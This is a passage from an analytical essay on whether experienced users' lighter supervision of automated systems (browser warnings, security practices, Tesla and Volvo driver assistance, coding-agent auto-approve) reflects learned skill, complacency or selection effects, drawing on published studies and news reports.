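Browser makers treated the high click-through rates as a fault to fix. Google showed users six designs for Chrome's certificate warning, 130,754 times in total. One design copied Firefox's warning, and it reduced click-through, but not to Firefox's level.

In *Improving SSL Warnings* (2015), Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues describe the warning design that Chrome later adopted. It made the safe choice a prominent button and put the option to proceed behind a much less obvious link. The share of people who stayed away from the site rose by nearly 30 percentage points. The designers also wanted people to understand the warning, but by their own account they failed.

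Redesigning the warning page changed what a large share of users did, even though the web had not become more dangerous and users understood the danger no better than before. This makes it hard to treat click-through as a judgement about risk. Extra effort also mattered less than one might expect. In the 2013 data, passing Firefox's certificate warning took three clicks, and about 85% of people who reached the last click went ahead.

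Other changes reduced the number of false alarms. Since 2015, Chrome has remembered for a week that a user chose to proceed to a site, so it doesn't keep repeating the warning. A later study of more than 300 million certificate errors in Chrome found that over half came from the user's own device or network, for instance a computer clock set to the wrong date. Chrome then began showing people what the actual problem was. Each remaining warning is now more likely to indicate a real threat, which raises *p* in the checking rule and gives people a better reason to read it.

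On some important sites, browsers don't let users continue past a certificate warning. Chrome already did this in 2013 for sites including Google, PayPal and Twitter, and such blocks made up 20% of its certificate warnings. Habituation can't weaken a block, but a block can be very annoying if the browser is wrong, so it suits cases in which false alarms are rare and the loss would be large.

### Copying what security experts do

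One could ask the people who know most about the risks what they do themselves, instead of watching ordinary users. In *no one can hack my mind*, Ion, Reeder and Consolvo (2015) asked 231 people who reported at least five years' experience in computer security, and 294 non-experts, for the three most important things they did to stay safe online.

The experts most often listed installing software updates, which 35% of them mentioned, compared with 2% of the non-experts. The non-experts most often listed using antivirus software, which 42% of them mentioned, compared with 7% of the experts. When asked directly, 73% of experts said they used a password manager for at least some accounts, compared with 24% of non-experts.

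The experts were ahead of the official standard on password changes. Only 2% of them listed changing passwords often among their top three security practices, against 21% of the non-experts, two years before NIST told organisations to stop requiring it. The non-experts' figure also makes it harder to argue that ordinary users had recognised that the rule was of little use.

To decide what to recommend, Ion and colleagues looked for practices that experts follow and consider good advice for people without technical skills, but that non-experts mostly neglect. Three stood out: installing updates, using a password manager, and using two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password.

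Requiring that experts both follow a practice and recommend it is a sensible precaution, because either test alone has a weakness. People who give advice don't spend the time it takes to follow it, so they tend to give too much. For *152 Simple Steps to Stay Safe Online* (2017), Reeder, Ion and Consolvo asked more than 200 experts for three tips each and ended up with 152 different pieces of advice. PortSwigger's *Proof that bombarding users with too much* reports that researchers in a later study found 374 separate recommendations online, and that neither users nor the 41 experts they consulted could easily say which mattered most. An expert who follows a piece of advice has at least decided that it is worth the trouble. But an expert's own practice may depend on skills that others lack, so it also helps to ask whether the expert would recommend it to a beginner.

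The survey shows why the second question is necessary. 38% of experts said they often clicked links from people they didn't know, compared with 12% of non-experts. One expert, after advising people never to open emails from strangers, admitted to doing it all the time and added, "I tell my mother not to." The advice and the behaviour can be consistent. If experts catch most malicious messages on sight, a blanket ban would inconvenience them more than it protected them. Beginners who copied them would be less able to recognise the malicious messages.

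Experts may also face different risks. They were less likely than non-experts to run antivirus software (63% versus 85%), and several said that the need for it depended on the operating system. They were also more likely to name using Linux as a safety measure. A Windows user who gave up antivirus software because experts had done so might have copied a decision that made sense only on another system.

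More basically, the study didn't measure whether the experts were any safer. It recorded what people said they did, and security professionals have an obvious reason to overstate how quickly they install updates. Ion and colleagues acknowledge this, and warn that expert behaviour shouldn't automatically be the standard for everyone else. They cite a study of a large company in which people with technical job titles such as "engineer" ran into more malware than people with titles such as "assistant". The technical staff may just have spent more time at their computers, or they may have taken more risks.

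Busse, Schäfer and Smith (2019), in *Replication*, repeated the survey with 75 mostly European experts and 288 non-experts. The most common expert advice had barely changed, with one exception, and the gap between the groups was as wide as before. The similar answers from experts on another continent are reassuring, but security experts read the same research and go to the same conferences, so their answers aren't fully independent. The replication also relied on self-reports, so it could confirm that experts still held these views, but not that the views were correct.

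The replication exposed a weakness in the original survey's ratings. Ion and colleagues had asked experts for a single score covering both whether advice was effective and whether people could realistically follow it. When Busse and colleagues asked about these separately, the answers diverged on several topics, including passwords, two-factor authentication and suspicious links. In the checking rule, effectiveness belongs to *d* and difficulty to *c*, and we can't tell from a single score which of them an expert had in mind.

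There are reasons beyond the survey of experts to think the three recommended practices work, which strengthens the case for them. An update closes a security hole that attackers may already know about. A password manager makes it practical to use a different password for every account, so a thief who steals one can't use it elsewhere.

They can also go out of date. Ortloff, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Replication*, surveyed 990 non-experts and 75 experts and found larger changes than in 2019. Two-factor authentication had become much more popular, while antivirus software had lost importance, now that Windows and macOS come with protection built in. The experts they interviewed hoped for more automatic protection like this, and for advice tailored to the user and their device.

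## Driver assistance: whether looking less often is skill or lost attention

Security researchers mostly know what people clicked or said they did. Researchers who study driving can use a camera to record where drivers look, so they have a better chance of finding out whether experienced users look less often because they have learned when it is safe or because their attention has drifted.

Partial automation steers a car and controls its speed, but the driver must keep watching the road. Tesla has sold two versions. Autopilot mainly keeps the car in its lane and at a safe distance from the car ahead. Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, can also make turns and respond to traffic signals. According to *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer* (Osmonbekov, 2026), Tesla added the word "Supervised" after California regulators accused it of misleading customers about what the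 software could do.

Most cars with partial automation monitor the driver. Some measure small forces on the steering wheel, and others use a camera to track the driver's eyes or head. If the system detects no sign of attention, it shows a reminder and then adds sounds. Some cars eventually slow down and lock the driver out of the automation. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues point out in *Finding windows of opportunity* (2024) that no car on the market can tell what a driver is thinking. Monitoring systems can only measure behaviour, and drivers can learn which behaviour they measure.

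### When checking less is complacent

Much of the evidence for automation complacency comes from laboratory experiments. In 1993 the psychologist Raja Parasuraman, with Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, had volunteers run a simple flight simulation with three jobs. The volunteers did two of them, keeping a target centred with a joystick and moving fuel between tanks. A computer did the third, catching faults on the engine gauges, but it missed some, and the volunteers were supposed to catch those.

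For one group, the computer caught a constant share of the faults, either 87.5% or 56.25%. For the other group, it switched between those two levels every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the unchanging computer had become much worse at noticing the faults it missed. They caught roughly a third of them, while the other group caught about four-fifths. In a second experiment, volunteers had only the gauges to watch and caught nearly everything. People could do the job, but they didn't do it well when other tasks competed for their attention.

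Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's 2010 review found complacency in experts as well as novices. In one experiment it describes, air traffic controllers were worse at spotting a conflict when their conflict-detection tool failed than when they worked without the tool.

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that missing a fault doesn't prove complacency. Someone with several tasks can't watch all of them at once, and should look at each one according to how often it goes wrong and how much that matters. Even a person who does this perfectly will miss things that happen between looks. To call people complacent, a researcher has to work out how often they should have looked and show that they looked less often.

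A simple example shows how such a standard works. Suppose someone oversees an automatic pump. Each check costs 50 cents of their time, and a fault costs $100 an hour until somebody notices it. Let *T* be the number of hours between checks and *f* the number of faults per hour. A fault goes unnoticed for half the interval on average, so the cost per hour is:

- 0.5/*T* for checking, plus *f* × 100 × *T*/2 for unnoticed faults
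- This total is lowest when *T* = √(1 / (100 × *f*))

The best interval between checks is one hour if the pump fails once in 100 hours, and ten hours if it fails once in 10,000. A pump that becomes 100 times as reliable therefore needs a tenth as many checks. Someone who cut back to a hundredth would be complacent, but an observer who hadn't done the calculation would see no difference between that person and someone who cut back to a tenth. Both would seem to have learned to trust a better machine.

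Moray and Inagaki were right that the 1993 experiment had no such standard. The experiment is still informative, because the two groups faced about the same number of misses on average, so the failure rate alone can't explain why one group caught so many more. Part of the difference may have been sensible, since people have a reason to watch a machine whose performance keeps changing.

Manzey and two colleagues later tried to answer the objection. They gave people an automated aid for diagnosing faults in a simulated life-support system, and worked out in advance which readings someone would need to verify each diagnosis. People skipped some of these readings, but those who had seen the aid fail during training skipped fewer. This standard is clearer but strict. If an aid is almost always right, it may not be worth verifying every diagnosis completely.

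Lapses in attention are riskier when driving than when overseeing the pump, because the damage doesn't build up gradually. When the car ahead brakes, a driver who looks up after one second may be fine, while one who looks up after four may crash. So the length of each glance away matters, as well as the total time spent looking away.

### Two readings of the same drivers

In 2019 Lex Fridman and colleagues at MIT published the best-known evidence that Autopilot users supervise it well. They put cameras in Tesla owners' cars and annotated 18,928 occasions when Autopilot was switched off, looking for "tricky situations" that could in theory have led to a crash. They found none in which the driver had missed the hazard. They concluded that drivers "do not appear to over-trust the system" enough to impair their supervision much.

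A result like this would support learning from expert practice. The owners used Autopilot for a large share of their miles, on real roads, and took over when they needed to.

But the sample includes only occasions when a driver took over. A driver who was reading a message when another car cut in, and who never noticed because Autopilot braked in time, wouldn't appear in it. To find missed hazards, the researchers would have needed to sample periods when the driver did nothing. Counting how often experienced users interrupt a coding agent also leaves out the problems they never noticed.

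The drivers also covered only about 112,000 miles with Autopilot on. They missed no hazards in that distance, but by the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as one miss every 37,000 miles. At that rate, a person who drove 13,000 miles a year on Autopilot would miss a hazard about every three years.

It is also unsurprising that the data contained no crashes. Figures in Osmonbekov's article imply that American drivers crash about once in 460,000 miles. At that rate, the chance of no crashes in 112,000 miles is 78%. If Autopilot doubled the rate, the chance would still be 61%.

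The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users*, a sharply critical article, discusses another limit of the study, which Fridman and colleagues also acknowledged. Autopilot made frequent mistakes at the time, and drivers may have stayed alert because they kept seeing them. If so, drivers might supervise a more reliable system less carefully. Similarly, the volunteers who watched well in the 1993 experiment had a computer whose reliability kept changing.

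Other evidence suggests that experienced drivers learn where the system is likely to fail. For *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (Nordhoff and De Winter, 2023), interviewers asked 103 users of Autopilot and an early version of FSD why they switched the system off. Many did so before anything had gone wrong, because they expected it to fail in bad weather or on an unusual road. Some didn't trust it on routes where they hadn't used it before. Others used it briefly after each software update to find out what had changed. These habits are sensible, and a beginner wouldn't have most of them. But these are drivers' own accounts, and in an earlier paper based on the same interviews, the researchers reported that some users faked attention by moving the wheel or slept while the system was on.

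A later MIT study by Alberto Morando and colleagues (2021) used data from the same project to model where drivers looked before and after they switched Autopilot off in non-critical situations. According to the main results, as quoted by Electrek, drivers looked away from the road for longer at a time with Autopilot on than when driving manually. The most frequent and longest of these glances went downward or to the centre screen for reasons unrelated to driving, and 22% of them lasted more than two seconds, in which time a car at 65 miles an hour travels about 190 feet.

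Glances at the road lasted about as long with Autopilot on as without it. Drivers therefore didn't make up for looking away by studying the road for longer each time they looked back, as one might expect if they were looking away skilfully.

The two studies don't contradict each other. Drivers could look away for longer and still look back in time whenever the road got difficult, either because they picked quiet moments or because they were lucky and 112,000 miles was too short a distance to reveal it. Fridman and colleagues examined only cases where drivers did respond, while Morando and colleagues measured how much less attention drivers paid to the road. Neither study shows how often a driver would miss a hazard that Autopilot also missed. And because Morando and colleagues compared driving with and without Autopilot, rather than new users with experienced ones, their results don't show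 whether the longer glances came with practice.

### What new Tesla drivers learned in a month

To see the habit form, Mueller and colleagues at MIT and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an independent American research organisation, lent a 2020 Tesla Model 3 to each of 14 people who had never used partial automation. They recorded every reminder to pay attention over a month and 12,161 miles of driving with Autopilot on.

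At the time, Autopilot monitored drivers' attention only through the steering wheel. If it didn't sense a turning force, it showed a small icon, a message and a flashing blue light. A driver could stop these warnings by nudging the wheel or turning a dial on it. Otherwise the warnings grew louder and more prominent, until the car slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

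The drivers triggered 3,858 reminders, 98% of which ended at the first stage. Over the month, the early reminders became more common and the serious ones rarer:

| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders that ended at the first stage, per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Reminders that escalated, per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Lockouts | 9 | 1 |
| Driver had a hand on the wheel when the reminder began | 80% | 43% |

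In the seconds around a first-stage reminder, cameras showed that the share of time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points between the first week and the last. Time spent looking away from both the road and the display rose by 9 points, and so did time spent on things unrelated to driving. Drivers still took about 2.8 seconds to put a hand back on the wheel after a reminder started, but they took it off again about a second sooner once the reminder stopped. Without the camera data, the second and third rows would suggest that the drivers were becoming more attentive.

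The drivers had learned how long they could ignore the road before the car did anything unpleasant. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) quotes the institute's president, David Harkey, as saying that if the car teaches drivers that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds", they will do exactly that.

Premise 2 of the argument from habit to rule holds here, because what the drivers learned from using the tool changed their behavior. Premise 3 fails, because they learned mostly about the reminders, not the road. A company that relaxed its reminders because experienced drivers seldom let them escalate would be rewarding drivers for learning when the reminders come.

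The study doesn't show that the drivers were in more danger by the end. Their lapses became shorter and more frequent, and long lapses are probably worse. IIHS says the effect on safety is hard to measure, but short lapses could become so frequent that the moments of attention between them are of little use. The reminders were also a poor measure of attention. In about half of the first-stage cases, the driver already had a hand on the wheel but wasn't moving it enough for the sensor to detect.

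The drivers also did not all learn the same thing. Twelve of the 16 lockouts came from one driver, and ten of the 14 drivers had none. The researchers analysed behaviour only around the reminders, so drivers may have behaved differently during the rest of the trip. The study lasted only a month, and the habits of week 4 might later have settled, got worse, or faded as the car became less novel.

### Three groups of Volvo drivers

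A companion study gives reason to doubt that distraction builds up with experience. In *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) lent 29 drivers around Boston Volvo S90 sedans with Pilot Assist, Volvo's partial automation, for four weeks. Volvo's dealer updated the software twice during the project, so the researchers split the drivers into those who drove before either update (group A), between the two (group B) and after both (group C).

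The researchers measured how much of the time drivers were doing something else that needed their hands and usually their eyes, such as eating, grooming or using a phone:

| Group | Weeks 1–2, driving manually | Weeks 1–2, Pilot Assist | Weeks 3–4, driving manually | Weeks 3–4, Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% |
| B | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| C | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% |

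In the first two weeks, Groups A and B were less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it, which suggests that they didn't trust it yet. By the second half of the month, their distraction with the system on had more than tripled. Group C was distracted about a third of the time from the beginning and hardly changed.

Group C's drivers were distracted before they had much experience with the system. Someone who watched only the last two weeks, when all three groups were distracted, might have wrongly concluded that group C behaved this way because they had come to know the system.

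It isn't clear why group C was different. They had the newest software, but the researchers also recruited them by a different rule, and they drove more than twice as many highway hours as either of the other groups. In training, the researchers emphasised the system's limits to groups A and B, but its benefits to group C. If that mattered, some of what looks like a user's own judgement about a tool may come from how somebody introduced it.

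The numbers for groups A and B are uncertain. Group B's 24.7% comes from only 0.6 hours of driving with Pilot Assist, so one long distraction, such as a meal, could have changed it a lot. Group A's overall increase in distraction wasn't statistically significant, though its increase in driving with both hands off the wheel was. Ian Reagan, who led the study, concluded that the technology was linked to more distraction in all three groups. That seems fair, but the evidence that distraction grows with practice is weaker than the evidence that it is linked to the technology.

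Reagan and colleagues write that, other things being equal, a distraction such as eating a sandwich should be safer while the car steers itself than while the driver steers. But drivers may do such things more often when the car is steering, and nobody had yet shown which effect was larger.

### What crash records add

Crash records should be able to settle that, but so far they show only that neither effect is overwhelming. In July 2024, IIHS and its affiliate, the Highway Loss Data Institute, compared insurance claims and police-reported crashes for Nissan and BMW cars with and without partial automation. They found no convincing evidence that partial automation prevented crashes beyond those already prevented by features such as automatic braking. Some of the equipped cars crashed less, but the difference was no greater on the kinds of roads where drivers use partial automation most. The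 National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American crashes, reached a similar view of hands-free systems in April 2026, according to a headline in Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026).

This weakens companies' claim that partial automation is a safety feature, but it isn't strong evidence that distracted drivers are in great danger. If people look away much more often with the system on and crash about as often as before, the system may be roughly making up for their inattention. The records don't separate new users from experienced ones, so they can't show whether that balance gets worse with practice.

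Tesla's own figures are more favorable. The company has reported almost ten times fewer accidents for its cars on Autopilot than for the average American car. Electrek points out that drivers mostly use Autopilot on highways, where accidents are rarer for everyone. In a June 2026 letter, Senator Markey's office (2026) told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, that Tesla appeared to have promoted FSD with "misleading and incomplete safety statistics".

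Critics' figures can mislead as well. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*, counted a record 236 crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance in July 2026, four of them fatal. But the number of crashes would rise as more people used the systems, even if each mile became safer. A fair comparison would use crashes per mile on the same kinds of road.

NHTSA's investigation of Autopilot, which it closed in April 2024, supplies the cases missing from Fridman's sample. It examined 467 crashes in detail. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. Autopilot drivers therefore don't always notice hazards in time, a possibility that a sample of takeovers couldn't rule out. Neither sample shows how rare these failures are, because NHTSA started from crashes and Fridman from takeovers.

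### Using habits to argue for less monitoring

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has drawn opposite conclusions about experienced drivers at different times. The Drive quotes him as saying that a serious accident on Autopilot "almost always" involves an experienced user. He blamed complacency, saying "we get too used to it". But experienced users drive most of the miles, so they would have most of the accidents even if they were somewhat safer than beginners. The pattern is therefore weaker evidence of complacency than it seems, though it is still a reason not to assume that experience protects people.

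In the winter of 2022–23, Musk took the other side, agreeing with a Twitter user that drivers with more than 10,000 miles of FSD experience shouldn't have to receive alerts about keeping their hands on the wheel. He said that an update was coming (Bishop, 2023, *NHTSA looking into Tesla's possible removal of FSD alerts for some drivers*).

This argues almost directly from habit to rule, treating long use as grounds for lighter supervision. If a driver covers 10,000 miles without a serious failure, then by the rule of three the rate could still be as high as one every 3,300 miles. The driver has probably learned where the software tends to brake for no reason or choose the wrong lane, because those mistakes are common, but has learned almost nothing about failures that happen once in 100,000 miles. The month-long Tesla study also suggests that many of these drivers would have learned how to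 satisfy the alerts long before 10,000 miles.

In July 2023 NHTSA ordered Tesla to answer questions about a software setting that let drivers go longer without a prompt to hold the wheel, and warned that relaxing the controls could make drivers less attentive. That December, Claims Journal reports, Tesla recalled about 2 million cars, nearly all of its vehicles on American roads, to make sure that drivers paid attention while using Autopilot. In 2024 Tesla began to rely on the cabin camera for FSD, so that drivers whose eyes were visibly on the road no longer had to keep nudging the wheel. That change was easier to defend than the 10,000-mile proposal because it applied to beginners too and replaced a poor measure of attention with one that was at least more direct.

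Later changes relaxed the standard itself. On a call with investors in July 2025, transcribed by MarketBeat (2025), Musk said that Tesla would "loosen up" on how closely drivers had to watch the road as it became confident about safety in each area. That November he told shareholders that the company would look at the safety statistics and then allow drivers to text, according to TeslaMagz's *Musk pushes texting on FSD as software grows*. When a driver asked in December whether the latest version already allowed it, Musk answered, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". Fortune (2025) reported the exchange and noted that safety experts said texting at the wheel was illegal. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Allows Texting While Using FSD In Certain Situations* (2025) explains that the car would stop warning the driver in those situations, but Tesla would not accept liability for what happened.

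Musk's reason was also about drivers' habits, but it didn't depend on their being skilled. He said in July that strict monitoring was a common complaint and that it led people to switch the system off, look at a phone while steering with a knee, and then switch it back on. In January, Fortune (2025) had quoted him describing a "perverse situation" in which drivers went back to manual driving to check their messages "so the computer doesn't yell at them".

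That argument is worth taking seriously. A check can reduce safety if people avoid it by doing something worse, as happened with forced password changes.

Whether Musk's argument justifies the change depends on how much more people text once the car allows it. Suppose texting while steering with a knee is five times as dangerous per minute as texting with FSD on. If everyone who now steers with a knee to text used FSD instead, their risk would fall as long as they texted for less than five times as long. But people who never texted at the wheel might also start. In the first two Volvo groups, distraction with the system on more than tripled within a month, even though nobody had relaxed the rules. A company with cameras in its cars could measure both the relative danger and the amount of texting before making the change, and publish the results.

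Carmakers could also address the problem Musk describes without loosening the monitoring. A car that can detect when a driver has switched the system off to pick up a phone could warn about the phone during manual driving too.

### Drivers filmed asleep

By 2026 some Tesla owners were publicizing how little they supervised their cars. *Tesla owners are now filming themselves breaking the law on FSD* (Lambert, 2026) describes posts by drivers who filmed themselves asleep, typing on a laptop or playing a video game. One boasted of having "beat the eye tracking camera".

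NBC News then found 43 videos that appeared to show people asleep in the driver's seat of a moving Tesla, 17 of them posted in 2026. Popa (2026) writes in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* that owners get past the camera with sunglasses, dolls' heads or photographs of themselves. One owner who sleeps while the system drives told NBC, "As it's gotten better, the taboo has fallen away."

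His remark could describe either reasonable learning or normalization of deviance. A system that fails less needs less checking, but a sleeping driver doesn't check at all, and in the pump example never checking is best only if the pump never fails. Tesla's manual still makes the driver responsible, so the standard hasn't changed with drivers' habits. Forty-three videos among millions of cars can't show how common sleeping is, and people who post them want attention. They do show that the monitoring can fail to detect sleep, when a driver certainly isn't supervising.

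In September 2026 Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, wrote to the transportation secretary with questions to be answered by 30 September. His office's *Krishnamoorthi Demands NHTSA Action After Tesla Drivers Caught Sleeping Behind the Wheel* (2026) lists them. He asked whether NHTSA had tested Tesla's camera with the lens covered or the driver in sunglasses, how many crashes since January 2024 had involved drowsy or inattentive drivers, and what findings would make the agency treat the monitoring as a safety defect. To answer the last question, the agency would have to commit in advance to what would count as failure, which NASA didn't do with its O-rings.

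He also objected to a message that Tesla had reportedly begun showing to sleepy drivers: "Drowsiness detected. Stay focused with FSD". Somebody too tired to drive is likely also too tired to supervise well. Osmonbekov raises a similar problem with Tesla's advertising to older people, because the drivers who would benefit most from a self-driving car may be the least able to supervise it.

American regulators have so far concentrated on what the software does and whether it leaves the driver time to react. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into 2.9 million Teslas with FSD, after more than 50 reports of traffic violations and a series of crashes. It is examining whether drivers had enough warning or time to respond when a car ran a red light or drove the wrong way. In March 2026, it escalated another investigation, of 3.2 million cars, into whether FSD detects poor visibility and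 warns the driver soon enough. That investigation covers nine incidents, one of them fatal. Newsday reports that Tesla has told the agency three of the nine wouldn't have happened with newer software. If that is right, experienced drivers have reason to be careful, because each update can also change the mistakes they have learned to expect.

In Europe, the Dutch vehicle authority approved FSD in April 2026, after 18 months of assessment and 1.6 million kilometres on European roads. Drivers there have to pass a tutorial and a quiz before switching it on. By September, five more EU countries had accepted the Dutch certificate without running their own tests. The assessment is confidential at Tesla's request, so outside researchers can't check how the authority judged whether drivers would keep watching after the first few months. As of late November 2026, Tesla still required every FSD driver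 to monitor the road, however many miles they had driven with it.

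## Whether experienced users are a fair sample

A driver who has covered 10,000 miles with a self-driving system liked it enough to keep using it. People who found it frightening, or who crashed, probably stopped much earlier, so the habits of those who remain could be a selection effect.

### A rise without any learning

Suppose 1,000 people start using a coding agent. Some are bold and some are wary, and neither type ever changes its habits, but bold users are more likely to stick with the tool:

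| | Newcomers | Sessions on auto-approve | Share who reach 750 sessions | Users left at 750 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 200 | 60% | 30% | 60 |
| Wary | 800 | 10% | 5% | 40 |

The average auto-approve rate is 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 10% = 20% among newcomers and 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 10% = 40% among the 100 people who reach 750 sessions. The rate doubles even though nobody has learned anything.

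This example is hypothetical. It roughly reproduces the rise from 20% to over 40% in Claude Code, but nobody has shown that Claude Code's users divide this way. It also assumes bold users are six times as likely to stay. If they were only twice as likely, the average would reach about 27%, and two-thirds of the rise would need another explanation.

Anthropic's data leave room for selection. The curve pools everyone who reached a given number of sessions, so not everyone counted at the low end is also counted at the high end. All of them had signed up in the five months or so before the study's release, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day, including weekends, which is heavy use even for a programmer. Anthropic also notes that the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, so many of the beginners probably joined months after the heaviest users.

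### Who leaves and who stays

People who suffer a loss may give up the tool and so be missing from a sample of experienced users. Epidemiologists call the same problem in workplaces the healthy worker survivor effect. As *Metalworking fluids and cancer mortality in a US autoworker cohort (1941–2015)* explains, the workers least susceptible to a hazard stay longest and so build up the most exposure, which can make the hazard look milder than it is.

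The effect can be strong enough to make a hazard look protective. In *Occupational exposures and kidney cancer among 25 000 male offshore petroleum industry workers*, workers with more exposure to asbestos or welding fumes tended to have less kidney cancer. This may be partly because workers need a health certificate to go offshore and can lose it if they develop conditions such as diabetes. Adjusting for length of employment largely removed the apparent benefit of benzene and crude oil but hardly changed the pattern for asbestos and welding fumes.

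A survey of people who use coding agents could be similarly misleading. If everyone who had an accident has quit, the remaining users will report none, however dangerous the habit is.

But this kind of departure should make auto-approve less common among experienced users, because the people who use it most are presumably the most exposed to accidents. It makes auto-approve look safer than it is, but not more popular. It therefore can't explain the rise in auto-approve in Claude Code, and may even have made that rise look smaller.

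A taste for risk could explain the rise if bold users get more out of an agent and so use it more. Good evidence shows that heavy users of AI can be different from the start. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot over six months of 2024. The most active users wrote more complex messages and brought more professional work, and they had stood out from early on, much like the Volvo drivers who were already distracted in their first two weeks.

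Individual users changed very little. Their messages became 6–10% more complex, for example. Changes in the user population were about three times as large as these individual changes, mainly because new users differed from earlier ones, and the gaps between light and heavy users were about ten times as large. Microsoft's *Engagement, user expertise, and satisfaction* reports that people who bring professional, technical and complex tasks are more likely to keep using the tool. Neither study measured attitudes to risk, and chatbot users have no commands to approve, so the idea that heavy users of coding agents are bolder remains a guess.

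Heavy users also count for more in any statistic based on sessions or hours. According to *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), OpenAI employees at the 99th percentile recently ran about 71 hours of agent work in an average day, which is possible only with several agents running at once.

Early adopters differ from later ones too. In Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026), a survey of 1,260 quantitative researchers, 20% regularly used a coding agent. The share was 39% among economists and 4% in education. Just over a quarter of doctoral students and postdocs used one, more than twice the rate among tenured professors, and researchers with typically male names were twice as likely to use one as those with typically female names. For some time, the most experienced users in these fields will disproportionately be young, male economists, so their behavior may reflect their age,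 gender and field as much as their experience.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) found this sort of difference on an online practice platform, where people who joined after AI became widely available practised differently from those who had joined before. The 1,712 users who were active both before and after the release of ChatGPT hadn't moved toward the newcomers' pattern, so the difference came mainly from who had joined.

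### Habits that spread because they pay

A practice can also spread because it brings speed or status. In *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, Smaldino and McElreath (2016) modelled how poor research methods could take over a field without anyone cheating. In their model, 100 laboratories test hypotheses, one in ten of which is true. Careful work takes longer, and journals publish positive results on new hypotheses but not negative ones. The laboratories that publish most are the most likely to produce new laboratories, which copy their methods with small random changes.

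The model's own figures show why carelessness wins. Take two laboratories that both detect 80% of true effects. The careful one wrongly confirms 5% of false hypotheses and has a 62.5% chance of starting a study in each period. The careless one wrongly confirms 20% but has a 76.5% chance of starting. If both test only new hypotheses, their expected publications per period are:

- Careful: 0.625 × (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 0.08
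- Careless: 0.765 × (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 0.20

The careless laboratory published about two and a half times as much, although 69% of its findings were false, compared with 36% for the careful one. Over many simulated generations, effort fell and false findings multiplied. Repeating other laboratories' studies slowed the decline but didn't stop it, even when half of all studies were repeats and the original laboratory's penalty for a failed repeat was 100 times its reward for the finding. Some careless laboratories escaped the penalty by luck and ended up with the best records.

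Smaldino and McElreath also examined 44 reviews of studies in the social and behavioural sciences published between 1960 and 2011. On average, the studies had only a 24% chance of detecting a small real effect, and this hadn't improved despite repeated calls for larger samples. The finding fits the model, though they accept it isn't conclusive.

A programmer who stops reading approval prompts may likewise finish more work, win promotion and train new recruits. The recruits would then pick up the habit, even if neither they nor the programmer knew how risky it was. How well the comparison holds depends on whether employers notice harm as reliably as speed. They would probably notice a deleted database but might miss a leaked password.

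### Copying the survivors

People looking for good practices usually study those who are still around. Denrell (2003), in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management*, argues that this makes risky practices look better than they are, because the organisations that those practices ruined are missing from the sample.

Suppose 100 cautious firms each earn $10 million a year, and another 100 gamble on a single product. Half the gamblers earn $30 million and half lose $10 million, so they also average $10 million. The firms that lose money then close. Anyone who studies the remaining firms will find 100 cautious ones earning $10 million and 50 gamblers earning $30 million, so gambling will seem to triple a firm's profits, even though both groups originally earned the same on average.

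Books and the business press make the bias worse by focusing on successful firms. Learning about the failures helps but may not be enough. Denrell thinks people call much the same behaviour visionary when it turns out well and reckless when it doesn't (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2004).

A beginner who learns to use coding agents from popular guides is in a similar position, because the guides come from people who have had success letting agents run. Denrell's argument shows that such a sample can mislead, but not by how much. The bias is probably smaller for programmers than for firms, because most programmers keep working after a bad command and some of them write about it.

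### The developers METR couldn't recruit

Selection recently spoiled an experiment on AI users, even though it was randomised. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had found that in early 2025 experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on their tasks when they were allowed to use AI. That August it began a second experiment with ten of the same developers and 47 new ones. The developers described each task they intended to do, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for it.

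By then, many developers didn't want to work without AI. METR (2026) reports that more developers declined to take part, and that 30–50% of those surveyed were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them by hand. One developer avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it. Another completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI.

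On the tasks that remained, AI now appeared to save time. The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with it and the new ones 4% less, but both estimates were also compatible with AI making them up to 9% slower. METR believes the true saving is probably larger, because the missing developers and tasks were the ones AI would have helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably drove some people away.

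METR concluded that the data were only very weak evidence of how much AI's effect had grown, and began redesigning the study. It could run a shorter, more intensive experiment, perhaps with better pay. It could also assign developers fixed tasks, so that they can't withhold any. A third option is to have each developer use AI for all tasks or for none, but even more developers might refuse to join.

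Random assignment didn't solve the problem because the developers had already chosen which tasks to submit. METR was measuring speed, but a study of supervision could easily go wrong in the same way. If researchers asked half their volunteers to approve every command by hand for a month, the people who most dislike approval prompts would be the least likely to volunteer.

### When the careful stay

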